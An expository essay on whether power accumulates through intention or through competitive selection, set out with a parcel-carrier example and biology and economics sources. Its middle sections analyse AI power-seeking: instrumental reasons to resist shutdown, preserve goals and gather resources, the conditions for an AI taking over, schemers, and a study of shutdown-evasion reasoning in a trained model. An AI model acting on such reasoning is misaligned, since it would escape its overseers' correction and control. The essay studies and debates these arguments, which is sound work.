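# Intentional and selectional explanations of why power accumulates

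## The two explanations and the difference between them

Power tends to accumulate, as when a few firms come to hold most of a market or a few states most of the world's weapons. People explain this in two main ways. The intentional explanation is that some agents wanted power and knew how to get it. The selectional explanation is that whatever happens to gain power outlasts its rivals and leaves more copies of itself, whether or not anyone meant it to. Biologists and social scientists have long drawn this distinction. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have taken it up more recently because the two explanations imply different precautions.

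Take an imaginary market with forty parcel carriers of equal size. Fifty years later, one of them carries three parcels in every four.

Perhaps its managers planned this. They thought that whoever controlled the sorting depots would control the trade, so they bought depots in their rivals' towns, ran those routes at a loss until the rivals gave up, and then raised prices. The explanation for each step is that the managers wanted to control the trade and believed the step would help them do so.

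Or perhaps nobody at any of the forty carriers thought about dominance. Each firm followed a habit that went back to its founding. Some opened new depots wherever land was cheap, some followed the railway, and one always put its next depot close to its last, because its founder disliked long drives. Closely spaced depots turned out to make delivery cheap. If this carrier grew by 10 per cent a year while the other thirty-nine stayed the same size, it would pass half the market in the thirty-ninth year and reach three quarters in the fiftieth, without any manager foreseeing it. The people in this history had goals, such as the founder's wish for shorter drives, but none of them aimed to control the parcel trade.

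Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes through resources, position or control over others. A night watchman with the only key to a warehouse can bring about one important outcome, but he has less power in this sense than a large parcel carrier, which can set prices and decide which towns have a parcel service.

An intentional explanation accounts for an outcome by an agent's goals and its beliefs about how to reach them. It need not assume that anyone wants power for its own sake, since power is useful for a great many goals, a thesis called instrumental convergence. A selectional explanation accounts for an outcome by some variants surviving or being copied more than others. A variant is one of several versions of a thing that can persist or leave copies, such as a firm's way of placing depots, a custom or an AI model. Its fitness is how well it survives and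 multiplies compared with its rivals, and the selection environment is the conditions that determine this fitness. For the carriers, those conditions are the cost of driving and what customers will pay.

Real firms rarely fit only one of the two explanations. John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated Standard Oil in 1870, and in less than a decade it dominated its market through superior efficiency and cheap freight rates negotiated with the railways. The company negotiated those rates deliberately, but its efficiency could have come from either intention or selection.

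Both intention and selection can produce things that seem to have a purpose, so the appearance of purpose doesn't show which explanation is right. In the chapter *Fitness* of the textbook *Philosophy of Biology*, the philosopher Elliott Sober compares a knife with a heart. A knife is for cutting because people make and use knives with that intention. Nobody intended the heart to do anything, but Darwin's theory shows how it can be literally true that a heart is for pumping blood and not for making noise.

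### What selection requires

The usual statement of what selection needs comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which later writers label variation, differential fitness and heredity:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
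3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations.

Peter Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, which quotes a later wording of Lewontin's, treats the three principles as conditions under which a population will change. None of the principles mentions a goal, a plan or a belief.

Lewontin's principles also don't specify how traits are inherited, so customs passed from parent to child can satisfy them as well as genes can. They don't specify why one type does better than another, and they don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster.

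Lewontin describes an experiment that shows how little selection requires. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put strands of RNA in a mixture of the chemicals and the enzyme needed to copy them. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a substance that interferes with copying. With that substance present, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0 minutes. At those rates, if the two started in equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary RNA by more than 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The molecules had no intentions, and which type filled the test tube depended on what the experimenters had put in it.

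Philosophers have since found problem cases for the three principles, several of which are described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. A population can satisfy all three and still not change if selection keeps several types in balance. Samir Okasha pointed out that a trait can also fail to spread even when parents with the trait tend to have more offspring and offspring tend to resemble their parents. This happens if the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose offspring don't resemble them. Among parcel carriers, for example, packed depots might help a firm open new branches, but the habit of keeping depots packed would not spread if the new branches of the fastest-growing firms ignored it.

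Firms pose a further difficulty because they mostly grow and last rather than reproducing. Papale's 2021 reformulation does not require reproduction and relies instead on differences in fitness and inheritance across the whole population. Something like this fits the carrier better, since it grew without leaving offspring.

In theory, the principles apply to molecules, populations and whole species. But in 1970 Lewontin found almost no direct verification of the many accounts of selection on units other than the individual organism, and thought it remarkable that biologists accepted the idea so widely. The same caution applies to markets and states, because showing that a market could meet the three conditions is not evidence that it does.

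Luck is also easy to mistake for selection. Sober's chapter notes that when two genes have equal fitness, their frequencies can change at random until one of them has taken over the population. Similarly, forty carriers with equally good habits could dwindle to one just through a run of good and bad years. The story of the packed depots is selectional, rather than one of luck, because the habit lowered costs and the lower costs made the firm grow.

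### Explaining a group and explaining its members

Suppose that every child in a room reads at third-grade level. Sober, who used this example in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), explains that the school admitted only children who read at that level. This explains why the room contains such readers and not others. It doesn't explain how any one child learned to read, since she would have read just as well if the school had turned her away. To explain that, we would need to know about her lessons and her parents.

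*Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (Witteveen, 2019) gives a more everyday example. Rose strongly prefers partners with blue eyes, which explains why all of Rose's partners have had them. This preference does not explain why Thom, the current partner, has blue eyes, because Thom had them before the two met.

Sober held that natural selection, like the admission rule, explains why a trait is common in a population, while inheritance and development explain why a particular animal has it. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, states the claim more carefully. Selection can explain why an organism with the trait exists instead of another without it. On Sober's view, it cannot explain why this very organism has the trait rather than lacking it, because sufficiently different selection would have produced different organisms. Karen Neander disputed this,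 as did Birch (2012) in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, but the debate concerns natural selection over generations, not filters like the school's, which act on individuals who already exist.

Suppose a parcel market has forty carriers, and those with depots close together handle most of the parcels. The selectional explanation is that such carriers grow. Why one of these carriers placed its depots close together is a separate question, and the answer may be that its founder disliked long drives. If a strategist had instead chosen the locations after studying delivery costs, aiming to win the whole market, the carrier's choice would have an intentional explanation, but the explanation of the market would be the same. A selectional and an intentional explanation can therefore both be true of one firm, as long as they answer different questions. They become rivals when people offer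 them for the same fact, such as why this firm ended up on top rather than any of the other thirty-nine.

### Selection of a thing and selection for a property

When a filter selects things for one property, the things it lets through may share other properties too. Sober illustrates this with a child's toy that sorts balls by size. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls drop through the holes to the bottom. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, then every ball at the bottom is green, but the balls got there because they were small, not because they were green. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls and selection *for* smallness.

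Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason.

Sober was answering an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that would undermine selectional explanations if it worked. Fodor held that "selection for" makes sense only if there is a Mother Nature who chooses or a set of laws about which traits are fitter. There is no Mother Nature, and Fodor thought there were no such laws, since being big helps some creatures and being small helps others. Sober replied that laws about fitness have to mention the environment, and that biology has plenty of laws that do.

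The toy is also a problem for Fodor's argument. In Fodor's version, round red marbles pass through round holes, and he grants that the device sorts for shape and not for colour, because a round green marble would also have gone through had there been one. Having granted that, he is poorly placed to deny that causal mechanisms in nature can determine which trait is selected for without anyone choosing, as when farm pests undergo selection for resistance to DDT.

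Harmful traits can ride along with useful ones. In the *Fitness* chapter Sober imagines zebras that are either fast or slow, and either resistant to a disease or vulnerable to it, with these fitnesses:

| | Resistant | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 3 |
| Slow | 2 | 1 |

Resistance is better than vulnerability in both rows. But suppose all the fast zebras are vulnerable and all the slow ones are resistant, so that only the 3s and the 2s exist. The 3s take over, and vulnerability to disease spreads through the herd even though it harms every animal that has it. The zebras survive because they are fast, despite being prone to illness.

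Selection can produce powerful firms in two ways. If a parcel carrier grew because its routes were short, and its market power was only a result of that growth, then there was selection for cheap delivery and selection of a powerful firm. If instead its size let it demand lower rents from landlords, and the lower rents made it grow faster, then there was selection for power. The two cases respond differently when the environment changes. For example, a ban on discounts for large tenants would slow a carrier that grows because it is powerful, but would have little effect on one that grows because its routes are short.

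### Kumar's question

In a 2021 blog post, *Intelligence or Evolution?*, the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar asked whether the long-run future will be better explained, in hindsight, by what someone wanted or by what selective forces favoured.

Kumar groups several ideas under each answer. "Intelligence" covers deliberate action, agents capably trying to do something, and the will of whichever entity is most powerful. "Evolution" covers natural selection, competitive pressure, the landscape of incentives, and "Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for traps in which competition drives everyone to a result nobody wants. In the comments, Kumar also puts markets under evolution, because the main contrast is with a unified rational actor that brings about the outcomes it wants.

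Kumar accepts that both explanations are good and describe events at different scales, but sets this point aside because it obscures the distinction between them. The post therefore makes the options exclusive, so that either someone was trying to produce the outcome or no one was. Kumar wants to know which will dominate in the long run. If neither will, Kumar is inclined to count that mostly in evolution's favor, since it would mean that no intelligence ever permanently outgrows the selective forces around it. Some commenters on the post doubt that the distinction is so sharp.

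A problem with the exclusive version is that showing no one was trying to produce an outcome does not show that selection produced it. The outcome could be due to luck, or it could be like a traffic jam, which no driver wants and which does not come about by some variants outlasting others.

Kumar reports being highly uncertain about the answer, but says that people's decisions about what to work on often depend on it. Those who expect intelligence to explain the future have reason to study what agents are and how to build them. Kumar's list of topics for them includes decision theory, probability, goal-directedness, moral philosophy, intent alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want), value learning (in which a system works out human values from evidence), and approaches to advanced AI that focus on a single agent.

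Kumar suggests that people who expect evolution to explain the future would do better to study economics and sociology, especially game theory, bargaining and social choice theory (the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision). Kumar also recommends the theory of biological and cultural evolution, work on aligning many AI systems at once, and governance, particularly efforts to improve global coordination.

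In the parcel example, if the managers planned their dominance, different managers would have meant a different market. But if the winning carrier grew because its depots were packed, it would still have grown with a staff who had only good intentions.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse with this one

Kumar calls the question very similar to whether the future will be unipolar (one dominant power) or multipolar (many), but adds that the two may not be the same. They differ because several agents can intend an outcome together, as when the directors of five carriers meet in a hotel and divide the country between them. One power can also come to dominate without anyone intending it, like the carrier that outgrew thirty-nine others through a habit about depots. Kumar's test is whether "capable trying" was the main determinant of the outcome, and a small group can pass it as well as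 an individual can.

Either explanation can apply to a good outcome or a bad one, although having Moloch on the list can make "evolution" sound like disaster, and a plan to dominate a market sounds sinister. The unplanned carrier won by delivering parcels cheaply, and a government might plan a postal monopoly so that remote villages get their letters. Fitness measures survival and copying, not whether anyone is better off.

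Under American law, the offence of monopolization depends on whether a firm used improper means to gain or keep monopoly power, not on whether it planned to dominate. The US Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* explains that the offence requires monopoly power together with its "willful acquisition or maintenance", as distinct from growth through a superior product, business acumen or historic accident. This resembles the distinction between planning and selection, but business acumen is largely skill at planning. A manager who schemes for thirty years to win the whole market with a better service is acting lawfully.

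## The case that power grows because agents want it

The intentional explanation is strong because power helps with many goals. Control of a postal service's sorting depots would help a manager who wants to get rich, and also one who wants every mountain village to get mail every day.

The most careful versions of the argument are about AI systems. People's ambition could simply be part of human nature, but nobody can assume that a machine shares it, so writers on AI have had to work out why an agent with quite different goals would want power.

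### From a goal to a reason for power

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. The forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* traces this early work to the observation that very different goals seem to encourage similar strategies, such as resisting shutdown and gaining computing resources.

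The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the observation into a general thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) first argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent has for its own sake. Intelligence here means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant machine could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. If he is right, we can infer almost nothing about a machine's final goals from its intelligence.

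According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, we can still predict some of what it will do. Certain things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For the sand counter, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The machine wants the sand counted, and counting will take years.
2. It compares plans by how likely each is to get the sand counted.
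3. In most of these plans the machine does the counting. If someone switches it off, the count will probably stop, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own existence.
4. If someone changes its goal to counting shells, the sand will also go uncounted. It therefore has a reason to protect its present goal.
5. More computers and more money would let it count faster and check the result, so it has a reason to acquire them.

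The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes a version of the last step from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that even a machine that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. Humans might be threats, and their bodies are physical resources.

A machine can have these reasons without feeling them as urges. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" here because people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so. The reasons do not always apply. Software that can copy itself may care little whether any particular copy survives, as long as some copy keeps the goal. An agent might also change its goals on purpose, for example so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

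Planners also want spare resources because plans go wrong. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, imagine two people taking the bus to an airport, one of whom has enough money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, only that person will catch the flight. The money is useful before anything goes wrong, and it would be useful for almost any other trip.

### The shutdown example

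A simple example shows why so many goals favour staying on. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Each outcome is permanent, and the agent cares only about which one it ends up in. If the four outcomes are all assigned random values in the same way, each is equally likely to be the best. Reaching three of them requires staying on, so staying on is the agent's best choice three times in four.

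The argument also works without random draws. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, to the four outcomes. In 18 of them, the highest value goes to an outcome reached by staying on.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems that generalise this idea. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each one. They say that something holds for "most" reward functions when, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour it as oppose it. In many environments, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward does best by avoiding shutdown under most reward functions in this sense, because shutdown is a single state with no way out, while staying on leaves many states it could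 end up in.

They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *V\** is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, *R(s)* is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. Subtracting *R(s)* leaves out reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards in the shutdown example are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and being on has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

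Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. If the rules stay the same but some other reward replaces the score, it is still best for most rewards not to die at once, because a living player can reach thousands of different endings. But they also construct an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, so the link between power and success is not perfect.

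Nothing in this model competes with the agent or copies it, so competition cannot explain why power is worth having. For the same reason, the theorems don't show that anyone else loses power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents of this kind would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when this would happen.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

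The 2019 theorems are about agents that always choose the best available option, which trained AI systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that retargetable decision-making is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. An agent is retargetable, roughly, if changing its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. An agent that picks at random among all the outcomes it finds good enough is retargetable. In the shutdown example, if we assign the values at random and at least one outcome is good enough, this agent also stays on three times in four.

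According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended this work in 2023 to agents that learn a goal from training. They argued that an agent with any of the goals compatible with its training would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* also stresses that the theorems describe tendencies across many goals, not facts about any fixed agent. Alexander Turner, the theorems' lead author, has also argued that trained systems do not optimise reward.

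So three in four is not the probability that a particular AI system will resist shutdown. If its designers gave shutdown the highest value, an ideal agent would switch itself off every time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

Some direct evidence comes from a trained model. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of a small language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved during the later stages of its training. A second AI model judged whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts, such as reasoning about evading shutdown, running copies of itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

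After the model had learned to imitate example answers, 19 of its 76 answers contained such reasoning. The number peaked at 35 early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for answers a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. By the end of training it had fallen to 9. The height of the peak is doubtful, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, against 88 per cent at the end. The test also measures what the model writes, which may not reflect any goal it has. Still, if training on rewards steadily made models more inclined to seek power, one would expect the number to keep rising instead of falling after the peak, as it did in this model.

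### When a reason becomes a decision

People have reasons to do many things they never do. In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith sets out what else must be true before an AI system "goes rogue", meaning it seeks power in harmful ways nobody intended. Carlsmith groups the conditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

Agency requires that the system be able to search for plans and choose between them, and that its behaviour come from that process. A language model may write a decent business plan without choosing its words by weighing their consequences. The system must also follow its plan through, and the plans it considers must include some that involve going rogue. A system that lacks these abilities might not seek power even if power would be useful to it.

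To be motivated to seek power, a system must care about some outcome in the world over a long enough period. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it wouldn't have time to use them.

The system has an incentive to go rogue only if doing so looks better to it than its best alternative, given everything it cares about. Carlsmith compares its choice to that of an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money on those terms, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught.

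Suppose her present life is worth 10 to her, a successful theft is worth 14 after allowing for her scruples, and a failed one is worth −20. At even odds the theft is worth −3 on average, so she keeps her job, even though she would rather have the money. Stealing would be the better choice only if her chance of success were above about 88 per cent.

Carlsmith expects developers to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, just by building useful products. An assistant that can help a company grow over five years has to make plans and care about results. The incentive condition is much less certain. Carlsmith thinks discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of Carlsmith's own earlier work, have been too vague about it.

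The incentive condition is easiest to satisfy when a system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. The risk of failure then hardly deters it, just as an employee who prefers successful theft to honesty would steal if she could not get caught. Scruples also matter less, because a system that will not lie can look for a way to take over without lying. Even a slight preference for having power could then be enough. But Carlsmith notes that developers might still block most of the routes if they could reliably instil a long list of inhibitions, including one against taking over at all.

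### How much follows when nobody knows the goal

Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but the time it would take to become a billionaire is worth more to Gallow than the money, so Gallow isn't going to try. Similarly, a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

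Defenders of the thesis sometimes reply that gaining power would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about what the superintelligence wants, and the argument was supposed to work without such assumptions.

Gallow imagines a machine called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires, and asks whether Sia, given *n* options, has a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing a particular one. Gallow finds that Sia is generally biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. Even where there is a bias, it may be weak, since one of ten options can have a better than one in ten chance of being chosen and still be unlikely.

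This conflicts with the theorems less than it seems to. In the shutdown example, staying on gives the agent more choices later, and Sia leans towards options that do that. It is still unclear how often seizing resources or disempowering people would also leave an agent with more choices. Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. Gallow's result supports Bostrom's view that it would, while *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

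Levinstein and Rushing take a position between Bostrom's and Gallow's by separating different kinds of power. They think we can predict that a capable agent will try to put itself in a position to succeed whatever happens, like the traveller with taxi money, but can predict with much less confidence that it will seek control of the resources people depend on. The presidency of the United States brings enormous control over resources, but it would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball. A machine that calculates pi might do better to keep a healthy economy producing computer chips than to seize the chip factories. They personally estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

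### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney (2025) tries to defend the part of the thesis that is true in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The paper describes an agent's position by the lotteries the agent could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Given a choice between the two, an agent with random goals is more likely to take the position with more power.

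Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, as long as the agent could do nothing and produce the same result as if it had died. Free information usually does too, because an agent can always ignore it. Gallow had objected that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that simple results of this kind still matter, because an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept some loss or risk to reach it.

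Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. With four outcomes, the proof comes down to a choice between two abilities. A veto rules out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others with 1/6. The value of each ability depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please:

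| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please takes the veto because it wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please takes the boost because it wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which ability an agent would treat as more power without knowing something about its goals.

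The problem largely disappears for an agent that could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would be worth nearly 1 to both agents in the table. The agent that is hard to please would value it far more than the veto or the boost, and the agent that is easy to please would value it about as much as the veto. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless their prospects without it were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. In a world with many strong powers, where seeking more is risky and nobody can hope to control everything, we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence. In Carlsmith's analysis, too, the argument is strongest for a system that could take over easily.

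One agent's gain in power need not be another's loss. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Agents become rivals when they want different things and will not give way.

### From power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a general tendency to seek power would fall far short of disaster. Thorstad separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs a third claim, that many agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad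 also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

In Thorstad's view, the power-seeking theorems do little to close this gap. They are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and an agent might avoid shutdown without wanting to rule anyone. Thorstad also questions the counting of outcomes, using an example in which the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. In the shutdown example, if Dreamland had nine such states and staying outside it still led to three outcomes, the best of the twelve would lie in Dreamland three times in four. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose to go there, and designers could make AI systems safe just by adding enough harmless states.

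A defender could answer that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states is not what matters, and shutdown being only one state is little reason to expect an agent to avoid it. This is a serious objection to reading the theorems as forecasts, because the odds depend on how finely the modeler divides up the world. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's original argument, in which the sand counter avoids shutdown because nobody would be left to count the sand.

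Thorstad's remaining objection is that real agents' values are not random rearrangements. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but not necessarily one Thorstad could easily have had. If blackmail and murder were added to the options, most rearrangements would rank a crime highest, but Thorstad would be no more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI system that can learn about morality and is trained reasonably well may be unlikely to end up with most of the mathematically possible values.

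Tarsney's partial reply is that if designers can't be sure they have removed a default tendency, even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and leaves open that they may be benign. To settle the matter, we would need to know which goals training produces, including whether it produces schemers, which behave well in training because deployment will help them reach some further goal.

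### What only planning predicts

If nobody at a parcel carrier planned, and habits spread only because they succeeded better than others, a habit could spread through the trade only after some carrier had it and began to profit from it. A planner, by contrast, can think of buying depots in rivals' towns before any carrier has done so, and have a good chance of succeeding at the first attempt. One such success could be luck, since firms also find new habits by accident, but a run of new strategies that all serve the same goal is hard to explain unless someone has that goal.

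Outsiders may be able to predict what an agent will achieve without being able to predict its strategy. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer. You would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know exactly where it would move, but you could be fairly confident that it would win. Likewise, someone who knew that a carrier's managers were planning to dominate the trade might expect them to gain control of the depots without knowing how they would do it.

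Planners can also act before they get any feedback. A chess player takes control of the centre of the board long before attacking the king, and a carrier's managers might buy land beside an unfinished railway. The land earns nothing yet and costs money to keep, so a process that favoured only what had already succeeded would not favour buying it.

When something gets in the way, a planner looks for another route to the same end. Levinstein and Rushing describe this with the philosopher William James's phrase "fixed end, varying means". If a town bans new depots, managers who want the town's trade may rent space in the railway station or buy a local firm that already has a depot. A carrier that only has a habit of building depots close together has no reason to try the station, because the habit has nothing to do with winning the town's trade.

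Finally, an agent can seek power when it has no rivals. If a country had only one carrier and no other firm could enter the trade, selection would have no differences between carriers to act on. The carrier's managers might still buy up the roads in case they needed them later.

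## The case that power grows because competition selects for it

When agents have rivals, power can grow even if hardly anyone seeks it, because those with less of it lose land or customers to those with more. Writers have worked out this selectional explanation most fully for societies that can make war on each other and for firms that compete in the same market.

### The parable of the tribes

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Andrew Schmookler (1984) proposes that civilisation developed through a process like natural selection, in which the variants are whole societies and their customs. He doubts the common-sense explanation that people chose the ways of life they thought would suit them best, because history contains so much tyranny and war, which few people would have chosen.

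The argument starts with early civilisations. Once people could farm and organise in large numbers, their societies could expand until they ran into one another, and no higher authority existed to stop one from taking another's land.

Imagine a group of tribes in this situation. If all of them choose peace, all can have it. But suppose one tribe is bent on conquest. Schmookler sees four possible outcomes for each of its neighbours:

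- Destruction: the aggressor wipes out the tribe and settles its land. When Melos surrendered to Athens, the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 colonists.
- Absorption: the aggressor keeps the people but reorganises their society to serve its own purposes. In about a century of rule over Ceylon, the British cleared large parts of the central hills for company estates and brought in Tamil workers from India.
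- Withdrawal: the tribe flees to a desert or forest that nobody else wants, and the aggressor takes the land it left.
- Imitation: the tribe stays independent by becoming more like the aggressor. Schmookler quotes C. N. Parkinson's account of Europe, in which France arose from fear of England, Great Britain from fear of Spain, and Germany from fear of France.

Suppose one of ten tribes is aggressive. It destroys two of the others, absorbs three and drives one into the hills, while the remaining three build armies to resist it. All ten original territories now belong to societies organised for war, although nine of the tribes wanted peace. No tribe can secure peace for everyone, because any other tribe can force the rest to seek power.

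Schmookler uses "power" more narrowly, to mean the capacity to get one's way against the will of others. Many parts of a culture contribute to it. Societies that work iron tend to displace those that have only copper, and societies with strong central leadership tend to displace those that leave more decisions to each village. Selection for power can therefore change how people work, worship and govern themselves, as well as how they fight.

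Power can grow this way without being anyone's main concern. Schmookler compares societies to a species of British moth that was once white. When coal dust darkened the surfaces the moths rested on, predators could easily spot the pale ones, and over generations the species turned dark. Darkness did not become the purpose of a moth's life or affect how it flew. Similarly, most people in a warlike society may spend their days thinking about crops and marriages.

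Schmookler admits that the comparison with moths fails in one respect, because people deliberately try to make their societies stronger, as moths would have tried to darken themselves if they had human intelligence. Aggressors attack deliberately, and the societies that imitate them do so deliberately too. A threatened tribe has an army because its leaders want to keep their independence and believe an army will help, which is an intentional explanation.

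The parable therefore combines the two explanations. Selection explains why no peaceful societies remain within the aggressor's reach, and intention explains how some of the survivors became warlike. But the tribes that imitated the aggressor would have preferred a world in which nobody needed an army, so they did not act from the kind of ambition that people usually blame for the course of history.

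### How well the parable fits history

As evidence, Schmookler points out that civilisations which arose more or less independently in the Old World and the New developed along similar lines. Competition could explain this, but so could people everywhere wanting similar things. Schmookler concedes that the growth of competitive power doesn't prove that selection for power caused it, because many changes that make a society more powerful also help it reach other goals. For example, an irrigation system feeds civilians as well as soldiers.

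Conquest also doesn't always transform the conquered society. When Spain conquered the Incas, it replaced the institutions at the top, but much of village life went on as before. Schmookler argues that a conqueror has the most reason to remake a society when the gap in power is wide, and that when the two sides are at a similar level, the conqueror can simply collect taxes. Conquerors may also be tolerant because people who accept their rule are easier to govern.

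The Mongol conquests of China look like a counterexample, because nomads defeated a much more sophisticated civilisation and then took on its culture. Schmookler replies that the nomads were backward in crafts such as porcelain and embroidery but not in war, since they had tight discipline and the best mounted archers in the world. This reply is fair only because observers could have seen those strengths before the battle. If "the ways of power" just meant whatever the winners did, the theory couldn't explain why one side won, because it would fit any outcome.

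### Firms that happen to make a profit

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) makes a selectional argument about markets that doesn't require intention. Economists usually assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian objected that maximising profit can't guide a firm's actions when the future is uncertain. A carrier might have to choose between a plan for new depots that would earn more on average but might ruin it, and a much safer plan that would earn slightly less on average. Either could turn out to be more profitable, so the aim of maximising profit doesn't determine which to choose.

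Alchian suggested looking instead at which firms survive. Profitable firms stay in business and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their managers intended. The survivors only have to do better than their actual competitors, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

To show how little foresight this takes, Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be after a few hours, though none of the travellers could. If the petrol stations were on another road, the traffic would end up there instead, even if every traveller picked the same road as before.

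The argument implies that interviews about employers' motives can miss changes caused by selection. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells a researcher that the rise has not affected how many people they hire. They may all be telling the truth, yet firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. A few years later, the average surviving firm will use less labour.

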